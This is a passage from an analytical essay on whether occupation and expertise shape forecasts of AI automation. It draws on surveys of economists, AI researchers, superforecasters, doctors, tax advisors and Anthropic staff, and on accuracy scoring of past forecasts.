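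Superforecasters differed from the experts somewhat more than experts in different professions differed from each other. In the 2025 rounds, superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%. By spring 2026, they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. A more concrete question concerned METR, an organization that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030.

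### Economists and AI specialists judge the same scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a larger questionnaire that separated expectations about AI from expectations about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

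Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, and a machine counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

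Respondents judged which scenario an expert panel would consider the closest match, as in LEAP's similar question. The table combines results from the paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 summary with the same title. Karger and colleagues merged the industry and policy specialists into one group of AI experts.

| | Average chance of moderate or rapid progress | Average chance of slow progress | Middle half of answers for slow progress |
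|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 39% | 17% to 60% |
| AI experts | 62% | 38% | 17% to 60% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 45% | 30% to 66% |
| Public | 59% | 41% | 20% to 60% |

The groups' average probabilities for slow progress differ by at most 7 percentage points, while the middle half of the answers within each group spans at least 36 points. Knowing whether someone is an economist or an AI specialist is therefore almost no help in predicting how fast they expect AI to improve.

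The groups differed more about what rapid progress would do. In that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Superforecasters (4.0%) and the public (4.5%) were in between. Economists expected 6% unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress, and AI experts expected 8%.

Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among the economists alone. About 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what growth would be in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would occur. Some of the 16% may be disagreement about AI, because two people who both imagine "rapid progress" can have different robots in mind. Karger and colleagues think this effect was limited, since the written explanations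 described broadly similar scenarios.

If surgery follows the same pattern, surgeons and AI researchers might disagree less about when a machine could perform surgery than about what hospitals would then do with it. If respondents follow ESPAI's instruction to ignore adoption, their answers would leave out much of that disagreement.

The study's main weakness is its sample. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) completed the survey, and the economists among them were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and region, which changed the main results little, but weighting can't correct for attitudes to AI that they didn't measure.

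### Differences inside the AI profession

The gaps between professions in these surveys are small compared with some gaps among AI researchers. In the 2016 ESPAI, forecast HLMI dates differed by 44 years between respondents educated in North America and those educated in Asia, twice the gap between Walsh's AI experts and his non-experts. Differences in gender, citations, seniority and question format don't seem to explain this. When Grace and colleagues held those constant in a regression, respondents educated in North America still predicted a wait about 2.9 times as long as those educated in Asia did, and respondents educated in Europe predicted one about 1.7 times as long.

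For individual jobs the regional gap varied widely.

| | North American minus Asian date, 2016 | North American wait as a multiple of the Asian wait |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 0.4 years | 1.0 |
| Surgeon | 9.6 years | 1.3 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.2 years | 2.0 |
| AI researcher | 14.6 years | 1.1 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 64.4 years | 1.6 |

North American respondents gave the later date every time, but for truck drivers the gap was less than five months. European-educated respondents gave the latest date of the three regions for surgeons and the earliest for AI researchers, so they don't fit a simple ranking of optimists and pessimists either. Some of this variation is probably noise from small samples. If it is real, the gap between groups depends on the job being forecast, whereas the formula for the own-job effect uses a fixed number of years for every job.

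Grace and colleagues found an 11-year regional gap in 2023, much smaller than the earlier one. But the 2023 gap is between Asia and all other regions combined, so part of the apparent decline comes from the choice of comparison group.

Neither seniority nor citations had a significant effect on forecast HLMI dates in either survey, although the 2016 estimates were imprecise. The 2016 data were compatible with a forecast wait anywhere from 15% shorter to 42% longer for a one-standard-deviation increase in seniority, and from 30% shorter to 17% longer for the same increase in citations. The larger 2023 sample makes a strong effect unlikely. Publication venue didn't seem to matter much either, since respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample in every comparison Grace and colleagues made.

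AI researchers are at least somewhat aware that they disagree. In 2023, 46% of those asked thought their view on HLMI differed a moderate amount from the typical AI researcher's, 10% thought it differed a lot, and 44% answered "Not much."

It's not clear why region matters so much more than experience. Where respondents went to university may affect which laboratories they know, what their colleagues expect, or how they interpret a question about machines replacing workers, but it isn't direct evidence of how hard it is to automate surgery.

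### Why the public is earlier in one survey and later in another

Non-experts in Walsh's survey expected faster progress than the experts did, but in LEAP's 2025 rounds the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public. The median superforecaster expected even less than the public, at 8%.

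One possible explanation is that the experts changed their minds. In 2017, Walsh's non-experts gave a 50% date of 2039, while AI experts gave 2061. By December 2024, ESPAI's aggregate date had fallen to 2042 under a stricter definition. If the public's expectations stayed the same, experts could now expect automation sooner than the public does.

LEAP provides some evidence that expert opinion changes faster than public opinion. In 2025 and again nine months later, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected rating rose by 0.20 points for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public.

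The samples also differed. Walsh's readers chose to open an article about AI and then take a survey about it. They were young and relatively affluent, and 85% had a degree. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. People interested enough to follow Walsh's link may have expected more from AI than the average person did. If so, his survey made the public's forecasts look earlier than they were.

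Groups also seem to differ less when asked about a broad description of the future than about a particular measurement. The economists' study overlapped in time with LEAP, but the public's average chance of moderate or rapid progress was only two or three percentage points below that of the economists and AI experts. The public gave the rapid scenario an 18% chance, compared with 14% among economists.

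Answers to LEAP's questions about METR's tasks suggest that how far off the event is matters too. The public's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours, so the public expected it to double in the remaining eight months of 2026. Yet the public's median date for eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, but the public's median answers are about ten years apart. Many people may have followed the recent trend for the nearby date and assumed the harder task was far off, without connecting the two answers.

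These explanations can all be true at once, and the surveys don't separate them. Putting Walsh's original questions to LEAP's public respondents would remove the differences in wording. If those respondents still gave later dates than today's AI experts, the reversal would have to come from changes in opinion or from the people sampled.

### Which comparisons involve occupation

Comparing experts with the public mostly tests the effect of expertise. The public includes drivers, nurses and shop workers, and averaging their answers hides what each group thinks about its own job. The table shows how close each study comes to asking several professions about several jobs.

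| | Respondents compared | Target occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh | AI experts, robotics experts, readers of mixed occupations | 70, reported only as totals |
| LEAP, AGI question | Four expert professions, superforecasters, public | All mainly non-physical work together |
| Karger and colleagues | Economists, AI industry and policy specialists, superforecasters, public | 43 broad categories, for employment |
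| ESPAI | AI researchers only | Four, plus all occupations |

The economists' study comes closest to a full comparison. Besides presenting the scenarios, Karger and colleagues asked each participant to rank 10 of 43 occupational categories by how much they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030, and to mark which would grow and which would shrink. Economists most often expected growth for personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the military, and declines for clerks, machine operators and assemblers. The ranking changed little under the assumption of rapid AI progress.

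Economists are fairly confident that employment of health professionals, the category that includes surgeons, will keep growing. That forecast is compatible with almost any date for a robotic surgeon, because health care employment depends on an aging population and on what hospitals and patients accept, as well as on what machines can do. The economists' answers showed no relationship with an earlier measure of how exposed each occupation is to language models.

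The same data include far too few economists and AI industry staff to show whether either group favors its own kind of work. Each person received 10 of the 43 categories, so an average category reached about 16 economists and 6 people from the AI industry.

Forecasts for larger sectors are steadier. White-collar work made up about 20% of the US labor force in 2025. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected about the same share in 2050, while AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%. All these respondents probably work mostly in offices, so comparing their forecasts can't show whether people's own jobs bias them. For care and service work, now about 46% of the labor force, economists expected the share to rise to 57% and AI experts to 50%, but the public expected it to fall to 42%. Many members of the public presumably do this kind of work, so they don't seem to have skewed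 their forecasts in its favor. Comparing the public's answers by occupation would be a better test.

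## What professionals expect for their own work

Several surveys each cover a single profession, whose members predict what machines will be able to do in their field. But nobody seems to have published a survey of surgeons that uses ESPAI's question, so we don't know what year they would give for machines to outperform them.

The closest surveys of surgeons don't ask when AI will automate their work. *Technology-assisted visceral surgery*, a study of how surgical technology spreads, asked 24 surgeons to rate which technologies could become significant in abdominal surgery within five years. Most thought AI could, but that autonomous robots were unlikely to. Their view is compatible with that of the AI researchers who in 2016 put automated surgery 37 years away, since someone who accepts that date can also expect little from autonomous robots in the next five years.

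*Current state and future perspectives of spinal navigation and robotics* reports what spine surgeons want from robots. About 70% wanted robots to cover more kinds of procedures, and 55% wanted them to include AI. The purchase price was a reason 77% gave for their department not having a spinal robot. These answers are about equipment for surgeons to use, so we can't tell from them when the surgeons think a robot could operate without a surgeon.

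### General practitioners judge six of their own tasks

Family doctors have answered a question much closer to ESPAI's. *Computerization and the future of primary care* (Blease, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018) surveyed general practitioners (GPs) in the UK in June 2018. Of the 1,474 invited at random from a large online network of doctors, 720 (49%) replied. For each of six tasks, the GPs said how likely future technology was to be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" doctors, doing the task at least as well as the average GP. Those who answered "likely" or "extremely likely" then chose a time range.

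The last two columns below count everyone who replied, including the GPs who thought replacement unlikely and so gave no time range.

| Task | Likely at some point | Likely, and within 10 years | Likely, and within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Prognosis | 53% | 26% | 45% |
| Personalized treatment plans | 39% | 22% | 33% |
| Referral to other professionals | 38% | 22% | 33% |
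| Diagnosis | 32% | 11% | 25% |
| Empathic care | 6% | 2% | 3% |

If we treat the answer that replacement is "unlikely" as later than any date, the median GP expected technology to be able to do documentation in 5 to 10 years and prognosis in 26 to 50. The other four tasks have no median date, because most GPs doubted that technology would ever be able to do them. But "unlikely" is weaker than "never", and a GP who saw a 40% chance of automated diagnosis by 2040 would also have given that answer.

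Very few of these GPs can have expected a machine to do their whole job, because it would need all six skills and only 40 of the 720 thought technology was likely to master empathic care. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care* analyzes comments in which some of them explained why. They saw communication and empathy as exclusively human, and many thought clinical reasoning needs a physician's judgement. If the GPs had been given ESPAI's instruction to ignore the advantages of simply being human, they might have left out some of what they meant by empathy. Their doubts about replacement therefore can't be compared directly with AI researchers' dates for surgeons.

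Fear of unemployment was probably a weak motive, because 97% of the GPs surveyed thought the country had too few GPs to meet demand. Attachment to the job doesn't seem to have mattered much either, because neither career dissatisfaction (about 38% of the GPs) nor burnout (a similar share) was associated with their opinions about technology.

The results for age are less clear. If people forecast later dates to protect their own careers, younger GPs should expect replacement later than older ones. Among those who thought replacement likely, younger GPs did expect it later for diagnosis, prognosis and referral, but the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.24 in size). Younger GPs were also slightly more likely than older ones to think technology could take over treatment plans, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were protecting their careers.

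The GPs' answers can't show an own-job effect without other people's forecasts for the same six tasks. Final-year medical students in Ireland, who answered similar questions about GPs for *Computerization of the Work of General Practitioners*, are the nearest we have to an outside group. They had not yet practised as doctors, and many will presumably choose other specialties.

| Unlikely that technology will ever fully replace GPs in | UK GPs | Irish medical students |
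|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 68% | 63% |
| Personalized treatment plans | 61% | 64% |
| Prognosis | 47% | 45% |

The students were slightly less skeptical about two of the tasks and slightly more skeptical about the third. The five-point gap for diagnosis could easily be chance, since its standard error with about 250 students is about 3.5 points. Only 8% of all the students thought automated diagnosis likely within ten years, compared with 11% of the GPs.

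So doing the job seems to make little difference to how doctors judge it. But the students had chosen medicine and learned from doctors, so they may share the profession's pride as well as its knowledge. Surveying engineering students would be a better test. Some people outside medicine were also skeptical about replacing doctors. The machine-learning researchers who worked with Frey and Osborne in 2013 judged that machines could not yet do all of a physician's tasks.

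### Psychiatrists and radiologists

*Machine Learning in Clinical Psychology and Psychotherapy Education* cites a 2020 international survey of 791 psychiatrists, in which 75% thought AI tools would at some point be able to fully replace them in documenting and updating clinical records. This is close to the 80% of GPs who said the same about documentation.

*Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care* surveyed 100 physicians in Saudi Arabia on how likely AI was to replace doctors in ten psychiatric tasks. For clinical documentation, 79% thought replacement was likely. The share was mostly between 40% and 58% for tasks involving diagnosis and assessment, but between 8% and 30% for detecting suicidal or homicidal thoughts. The physicians had some familiarity with the technology, since 69% already used AI tools to answer clinical questions.

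Only 34 of the 100 were psychiatrists, and the rest were family doctors, so the sample includes people judging another specialty's work. The percentages combine the two groups. If the family doctors thought psychiatric diagnosis was easier to automate than the psychiatrists did, that would hint at an own-job effect. But psychiatrists might simply be more skeptical about AI, so confirming the effect would require both groups to rate the tasks of family medicine as well.

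Doctors in all three surveys gave high figures for paperwork. They may be right, since documentation is text that a machine can produce without examining a patient. But many doctors would also be glad to lose the paperwork, and the GPs' comments mention less administration as a benefit of the technology. Doctors who hoped to lose the paperwork and keep the diagnosing would give much the same answers as doctors who judged both tasks correctly.

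Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Pride could explain this, but the radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can lead them to give AI's advice too much weight. For example, if a radiologist and the AI have both noticed the same shadow on a scan, the AI's opinion adds little, and treating it as separate evidence counts the shadow twice.

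### Tax advisors judge their own job and their employees' jobs

Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues asked German tax advisors how automatable their own job and three related ones were. The advisors rated tax clerks' work the most automatable, followed by that of certified tax assistants, and gave lower figures for tax advisors and auditors. Their ranking was much the same as the government research institute's.

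For all four jobs, most estimates were below the institute's figures, but a strong own-job effect should have made the shortfall especially large for tax advisors. About 98% of respondents were below the institute's figure for tax advisors, compared with 89% for auditors, which is a slight sign of such an effect. But the institute's figures are 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors, so a respondent who answered 60% for both would be below the first and above the second. The percentages for clerks are even harder to interpret because the institute's figure is 100%, so any lower answer counts as too low. The average gap between the estimates and the institute's figure for each job would be a fairer measure.

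Information about their employees' jobs also changed respondents' estimates for their own. One group saw the institute's figures only for clerks and assistants, yet raised its estimates for tax advisors and auditors too. Brüll and colleagues suggest that this group's estimates may have risen even more for the higher-skilled jobs than for clerks and assistants. Someone determined to protect the profession could have accepted that software can do a clerk's work but insisted that an advisor's work is different.

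Limited knowledge of the technology is a more likely reason for the low estimates. In firms with three or fewer employees, over two-thirds of respondents said they never used generative AI. Self-interest would, if anything, have made respondents overestimate how much of the clerks' work software could do. Three-quarters of them were self-employed, and German law largely fixes the fees for tax advice, so a firm whose clerks work faster can serve more clients and earn more. Respondents who saw the institute's figures did expect higher revenue and profit.

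The employers' estimates may also have been better than the institute's. The institute lists the core tasks of each job, calculates the share that current technology could do without human help, and gives every task equal weight. An employer knows that one task may take up most of a clerk's day, and that awkward cases take longer than you would expect from the list. The firms that saw the figures didn't change their hiring plans, dismissal plans or job advertisements, so they didn't behave as though software could already replace all their clerks. This doesn't refute the institute's figures, because firms can have good reasons to keep employing people whose work is automatable.

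Brüll and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Lergetporer and colleagues, in which workers underestimated how automatable their own occupations were. That result can't show whether the workers misjudged their own jobs in particular or automation in general. The survey of tax advisors can partly distinguish the two because it covered four jobs.

### Staff at an AI company and workers elsewhere

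Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could take on four-fifths or more of their work by 2030, compared with one in twenty US workers. In August 2026 the company polled 1,334 employees from every department, and the polling firm Morning Consult put most of the same questions to 10,980 US adults. The table gives more of the study's results. The last row comes from a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), according to which Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model.

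| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The median Anthropic staff member also expected AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents expected AI researchers' work to be automated decades after surgeons' work. The two results aren't directly comparable, since 95% of the work is not all of it and many Anthropic staff aren't researchers. Still, the Anthropic survey is evidence that not everyone who works on AI is reluctant to imagine machines doing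 their work.

That is evidence against a strong, universal tendency to protect one's own job. A weak one is still possible, because staff who privately expected AI to do 90% of their work may have answered 75%. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* also reports that 95% of them thought Anthropic would employ more people within a year. They weren't predicting that they would lose their jobs, and it's easier to say that AI will do three-quarters of your current work if you expect your employer to give you other work.

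The gap between 75% and 28% is too large for differences in survey method to explain. The US survey, unlike the staff poll, let people answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Even if 21% answered "don't know" about their own work, and all of them would otherwise have given the staff's average of 75%, including them would raise the US average only to about 38%. The US respondents had joined an online panel by choice, so the survey missed people who don't use the internet, but including those people would hardly have raised the average.

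Each group judged only its own work, so the gap could come from the groups' views of AI, their kinds of work, or how they judge their own jobs.

The staff were also far more optimistic about Nobel-level discoveries, which are hardly anyone's own job, so the two groups' views of AI clearly differ. They roughly agreed about what AI can do now, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve. Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. That link should have been weaker if many people had thought their own work was an exception.

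The kind of work people do also affects what they expect. Anthropic's staff mostly work with computers, while many US workers drive, build or care for people. IT之家 reports that workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work, while those in technology, business and finance expected a larger share. We would expect this order if people were judging what their jobs involve, but it would also appear if workers in every occupation understated the share by the same amount.

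Anthropic staff also know things that most workers don't. They can spend more on AI tools and often try models before the public can. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, thinks the company is about 18 months ahead of the wider economy in using AI. That lead could explain the whole gap only if AI's share of a typical US job rose from 28% to 75% in 18 months, so something else must contribute.

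Selection is one possible explanation, since people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees who stop believing in it may leave. The company's interests are another. An AI developer benefits when customers and investors expect rapid progress, and its staff may absorb that optimism or want to encourage it. The poll was internal and the staff gave their own views, not the company's forecasts, but the company's interests could still have influenced their answers.

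Because the poll covered every department, Anthropic could compare its lawyers, recruiters and accountants with people in the same occupations elsewhere, which would remove much of the difference in work between the two groups. Polling new employees on their first day and again a year later would help separate the beliefs they brought from what they learned at the company. Asking Anthropic's employees and the outside professionals about each other's jobs would show whether either group treats its own as an exception.

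### My job and my colleagues' jobs

People who already use AI can expect it to do a lot of their work without feeling threatened. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links a survey of Claude users to how they use the model. Those who delegated the most to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the following year, but were also the most optimistic about how this would affect their pay and job security.

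The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* describes a survey of about 9,700 AI users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, but only 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues losing their jobs than about losing their own.

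Junior and senior workers seem to agree that junior work is more exposed. Early-career workers were more worried about losing their jobs than experienced workers were, and they thought AI could already do more of their work. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. If each group were mainly protecting its own position by expecting automation to happen to somebody else, junior workers would have given low figures for themselves as well.

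They may all be right. NDTV reports that Anthropic itself has sharply reduced the share of junior technical staff among its new hires as AI agents take on more work. The survey can't show whether senior workers exaggerate the difference, because junior workers did not estimate how much of a senior colleague's work AI could do.

The progress users expected also varied surprisingly little by occupation. *Snippets from the Anthropic Economic Index June 2026 report, emphasis mine*, a forum post, quotes a comparison of the share of tasks people thought AI could do now with the share they expected it to do in 12 months. The increase was about the same in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. A software engineer and a construction manager would expect roughly the same progress, although they start from different levels. If people in some professions were much more protective of their work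 than others, and this made them forecast slower progress, the increases should have differed. However, people in a profession could still understate what AI can do both now and in a year, which would leave the increase unchanged.

Whether these workers overestimate or underestimate AI depends on the benchmark. Their estimates of how much of their work AI could already do were higher than its actual use in their occupations, but lower than a theoretical upper limit. The respondents use AI more than most people, so a comparison with use across a whole occupation may make their estimates look too high.

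### What workers want and what they think possible

People can think AI is capable of a task and still not want to hand it over. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes an Anthropic survey of Americans in which about 75% of respondents rated AI at least as good as humans at research. Most still did not want AI doing their own work.

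The same distinction applies to WORKBank, the database in which Shao and colleagues compare workers' wishes for AI to do each task with experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it. Suppose a teacher rates their desire for AI to write comments on pupils' essays at 2 out of 5, and an expert rates AI's ability to do so at 4. The teacher may agree with the expert about AI's ability but enjoy writing the comments, or think that pupils deserve a person's attention. The two-point difference can help identify work that companies could automate against workers' wishes, but it can't show that workers misjudge what AI can do.

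Anthropic found that Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more worried about AI causing job losses than people with a high school education or less. Worry was highest among people whose work overlaps more with what people ask AI to do. This counts against the idea that people simply deny the threat, but worry about job losses is not a forecast of when AI will automate work.

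A survey could look for wishful thinking by asking workers, for each of their tasks, whether they want a machine to do it and when they think one could. People in other occupations would read a description of the same tasks and also estimate dates. If workers gave later dates than outsiders for the tasks they wanted to keep, but similar dates for the ones they were glad to lose, wishful thinking would be a plausible cause. If they gave later dates for both kinds, they more likely knew of difficulties that the description left out. GPs would be good subjects because they seem happy to lose the paperwork but reluctant to give up diagnosis.

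## Which groups have forecast AI more accurately

A respondent's occupation may matter less than their forecasting skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that specialists have often forecast their own subjects poorly. If so, it would be better to ask superforecasters than surgeons or AI researchers about the automation of either job.

### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* tests this idea. Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

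The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

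| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Their general forecasting skill didn't offset the advantage the experts had from what they knew or believed about AI.

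If the four results are independent, we can multiply the ratios in the last column, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If all four came from the same unexpected improvement in language models, they count as roughly one observation, and the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1, because the same few models did well on all these tests.

The summary gives one figure for all domain experts, so it doesn't separate AI researchers from people who study AI policy or risk. People who agree to spend months discussing threats to humanity may also expect faster AI progress than their colleagues. The result is therefore better evidence about this group than about AI researchers in general.

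Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. The superforecasters did better on some questions about climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

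The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. A habit of doubting rapid change would produce this pattern even if they had no insight into either field.

Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have failed on the AI tests, where scores rose a lot, so this comparison is weak evidence about who should forecast AI.

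The median of the tournament participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, a gain more than five times as large as the gap between the groups. This is a reason to ask several kinds of people about surgery instead of looking for the profession with the best record. But members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so whether adding people helps depends on who they are.

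### Early results from LEAP

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, began three years after the tournament. Its members had already seen ChatGPT and its successors, but they still underestimated some results. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 33% on one set of those problems. Sets differ in difficulty, and on a small set a few extra solutions can raise the score by several points, so 33% may overstate the model's general ability. Even so, the forecast was too low unless 33% overstates that ability by more than a factor of two.

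This result covers only the median expert, so it can't show how the professions rank. The panel's forecasts of METR's measurements let us compare experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May 2026, 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% reliability for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Compared with the May result |
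|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | Already exceeded by 6 minutes |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 18 minutes longer |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 24 minutes longer |

AI had passed the public's forecast before the survey closed, and it had more than seven months left to pass the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. Those two forecasts were only six minutes apart, which is too close to show that either group was more accurate. Some people may have answered in the survey's last three days, after METR had published the new result.

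Superforecasters' predicted dates for AGI showed that by 2026 they no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. A group that was less accurate in 2022 may therefore not be less accurate now, particularly if its members learn well from their mistakes.

### Scoring the ESPAI tasks

ESPAI's forecasts for individual tasks provide a longer record of AI researchers' accuracy. Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and judged that AI had accomplished 10 of them by February 2023. He estimated that the researchers' probabilities implied about 9.

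He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Giving an 80% chance to something that happened scores 0.04, giving it 30% scores 0.49, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected two-thirds as long. They therefore seem to have judged the general pace of progress fairly well up to that point.

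The researchers were less successful at judging which tasks would come first. Nine of 32 tasks is 28%, and giving every task that same 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Still, Levermore found that shuffling their forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so their order was better than a random one. His method rounds many probabilities down, which may hide some of the researchers' skill.

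AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and computer code, and more slowly in games and robotics. This matters when comparing their forecasts for surgery with those for their own work, much of which is writing text and code.

A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's analysis, suspected that the 2016 respondents had been lucky. The commenter pointed out that the 2022 respondents had expected AI to need five years for several tasks that ChatGPT accomplished within months of the survey, and for at least one that AI had clearly accomplished already.

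The survey itself may partly explain why the 2022 forecasts were inaccurate. AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not AI had already accomplished it. Respondents could answer "0 years", but asking how long a task will take implies that AI can't do it yet. Respondents may also have set a higher standard than the commenter did for counting a task as accomplished.

### Tasks close to AI research and far from it

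In the table below, a positive error means that AI did the task sooner than forecast. The 2016 dates are the medians that Levermore lists, which can differ by several years from Grace and colleagues' combined dates. The 2023 dates come from the combined forecasts. "Close" tasks involve the programming, mathematics or writing that AI researchers do themselves.

| Task | Survey | 50% date | Outcome | Signed error |
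|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Close to AI research** | | | | |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | At least +3 years |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2051 | Reported in 2025 | About +26 |
| Write a machine learning paper good enough for a leading conference | 2023 | 2042 | Disputed | +16 if done by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Disputed | +19 if done by 2026 |
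| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Disputed | +24 if done by 2026 |
| **Far from AI research** | | | | |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2019 | Done in 2019 | About 0 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2016 | 2026 | Done by February 2023 | At least +3 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 | Negative |
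| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 | −1 or lower |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 | −2 or lower |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due | Unknown |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition problems, on which the best student scored 90. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the same 2051 forecast for the Putnam and a 2066 forecast for publishable theorems. The 2023 respondents expected publishable theorems about two decades sooner.

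The evidence on theorems is substantial but incomplete. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but not that a top journal would publish it. ESPAI's task also requires the system to choose the theorems itself and to do this routinely, which outsiders cannot easily confirm while the model remains unreleased.

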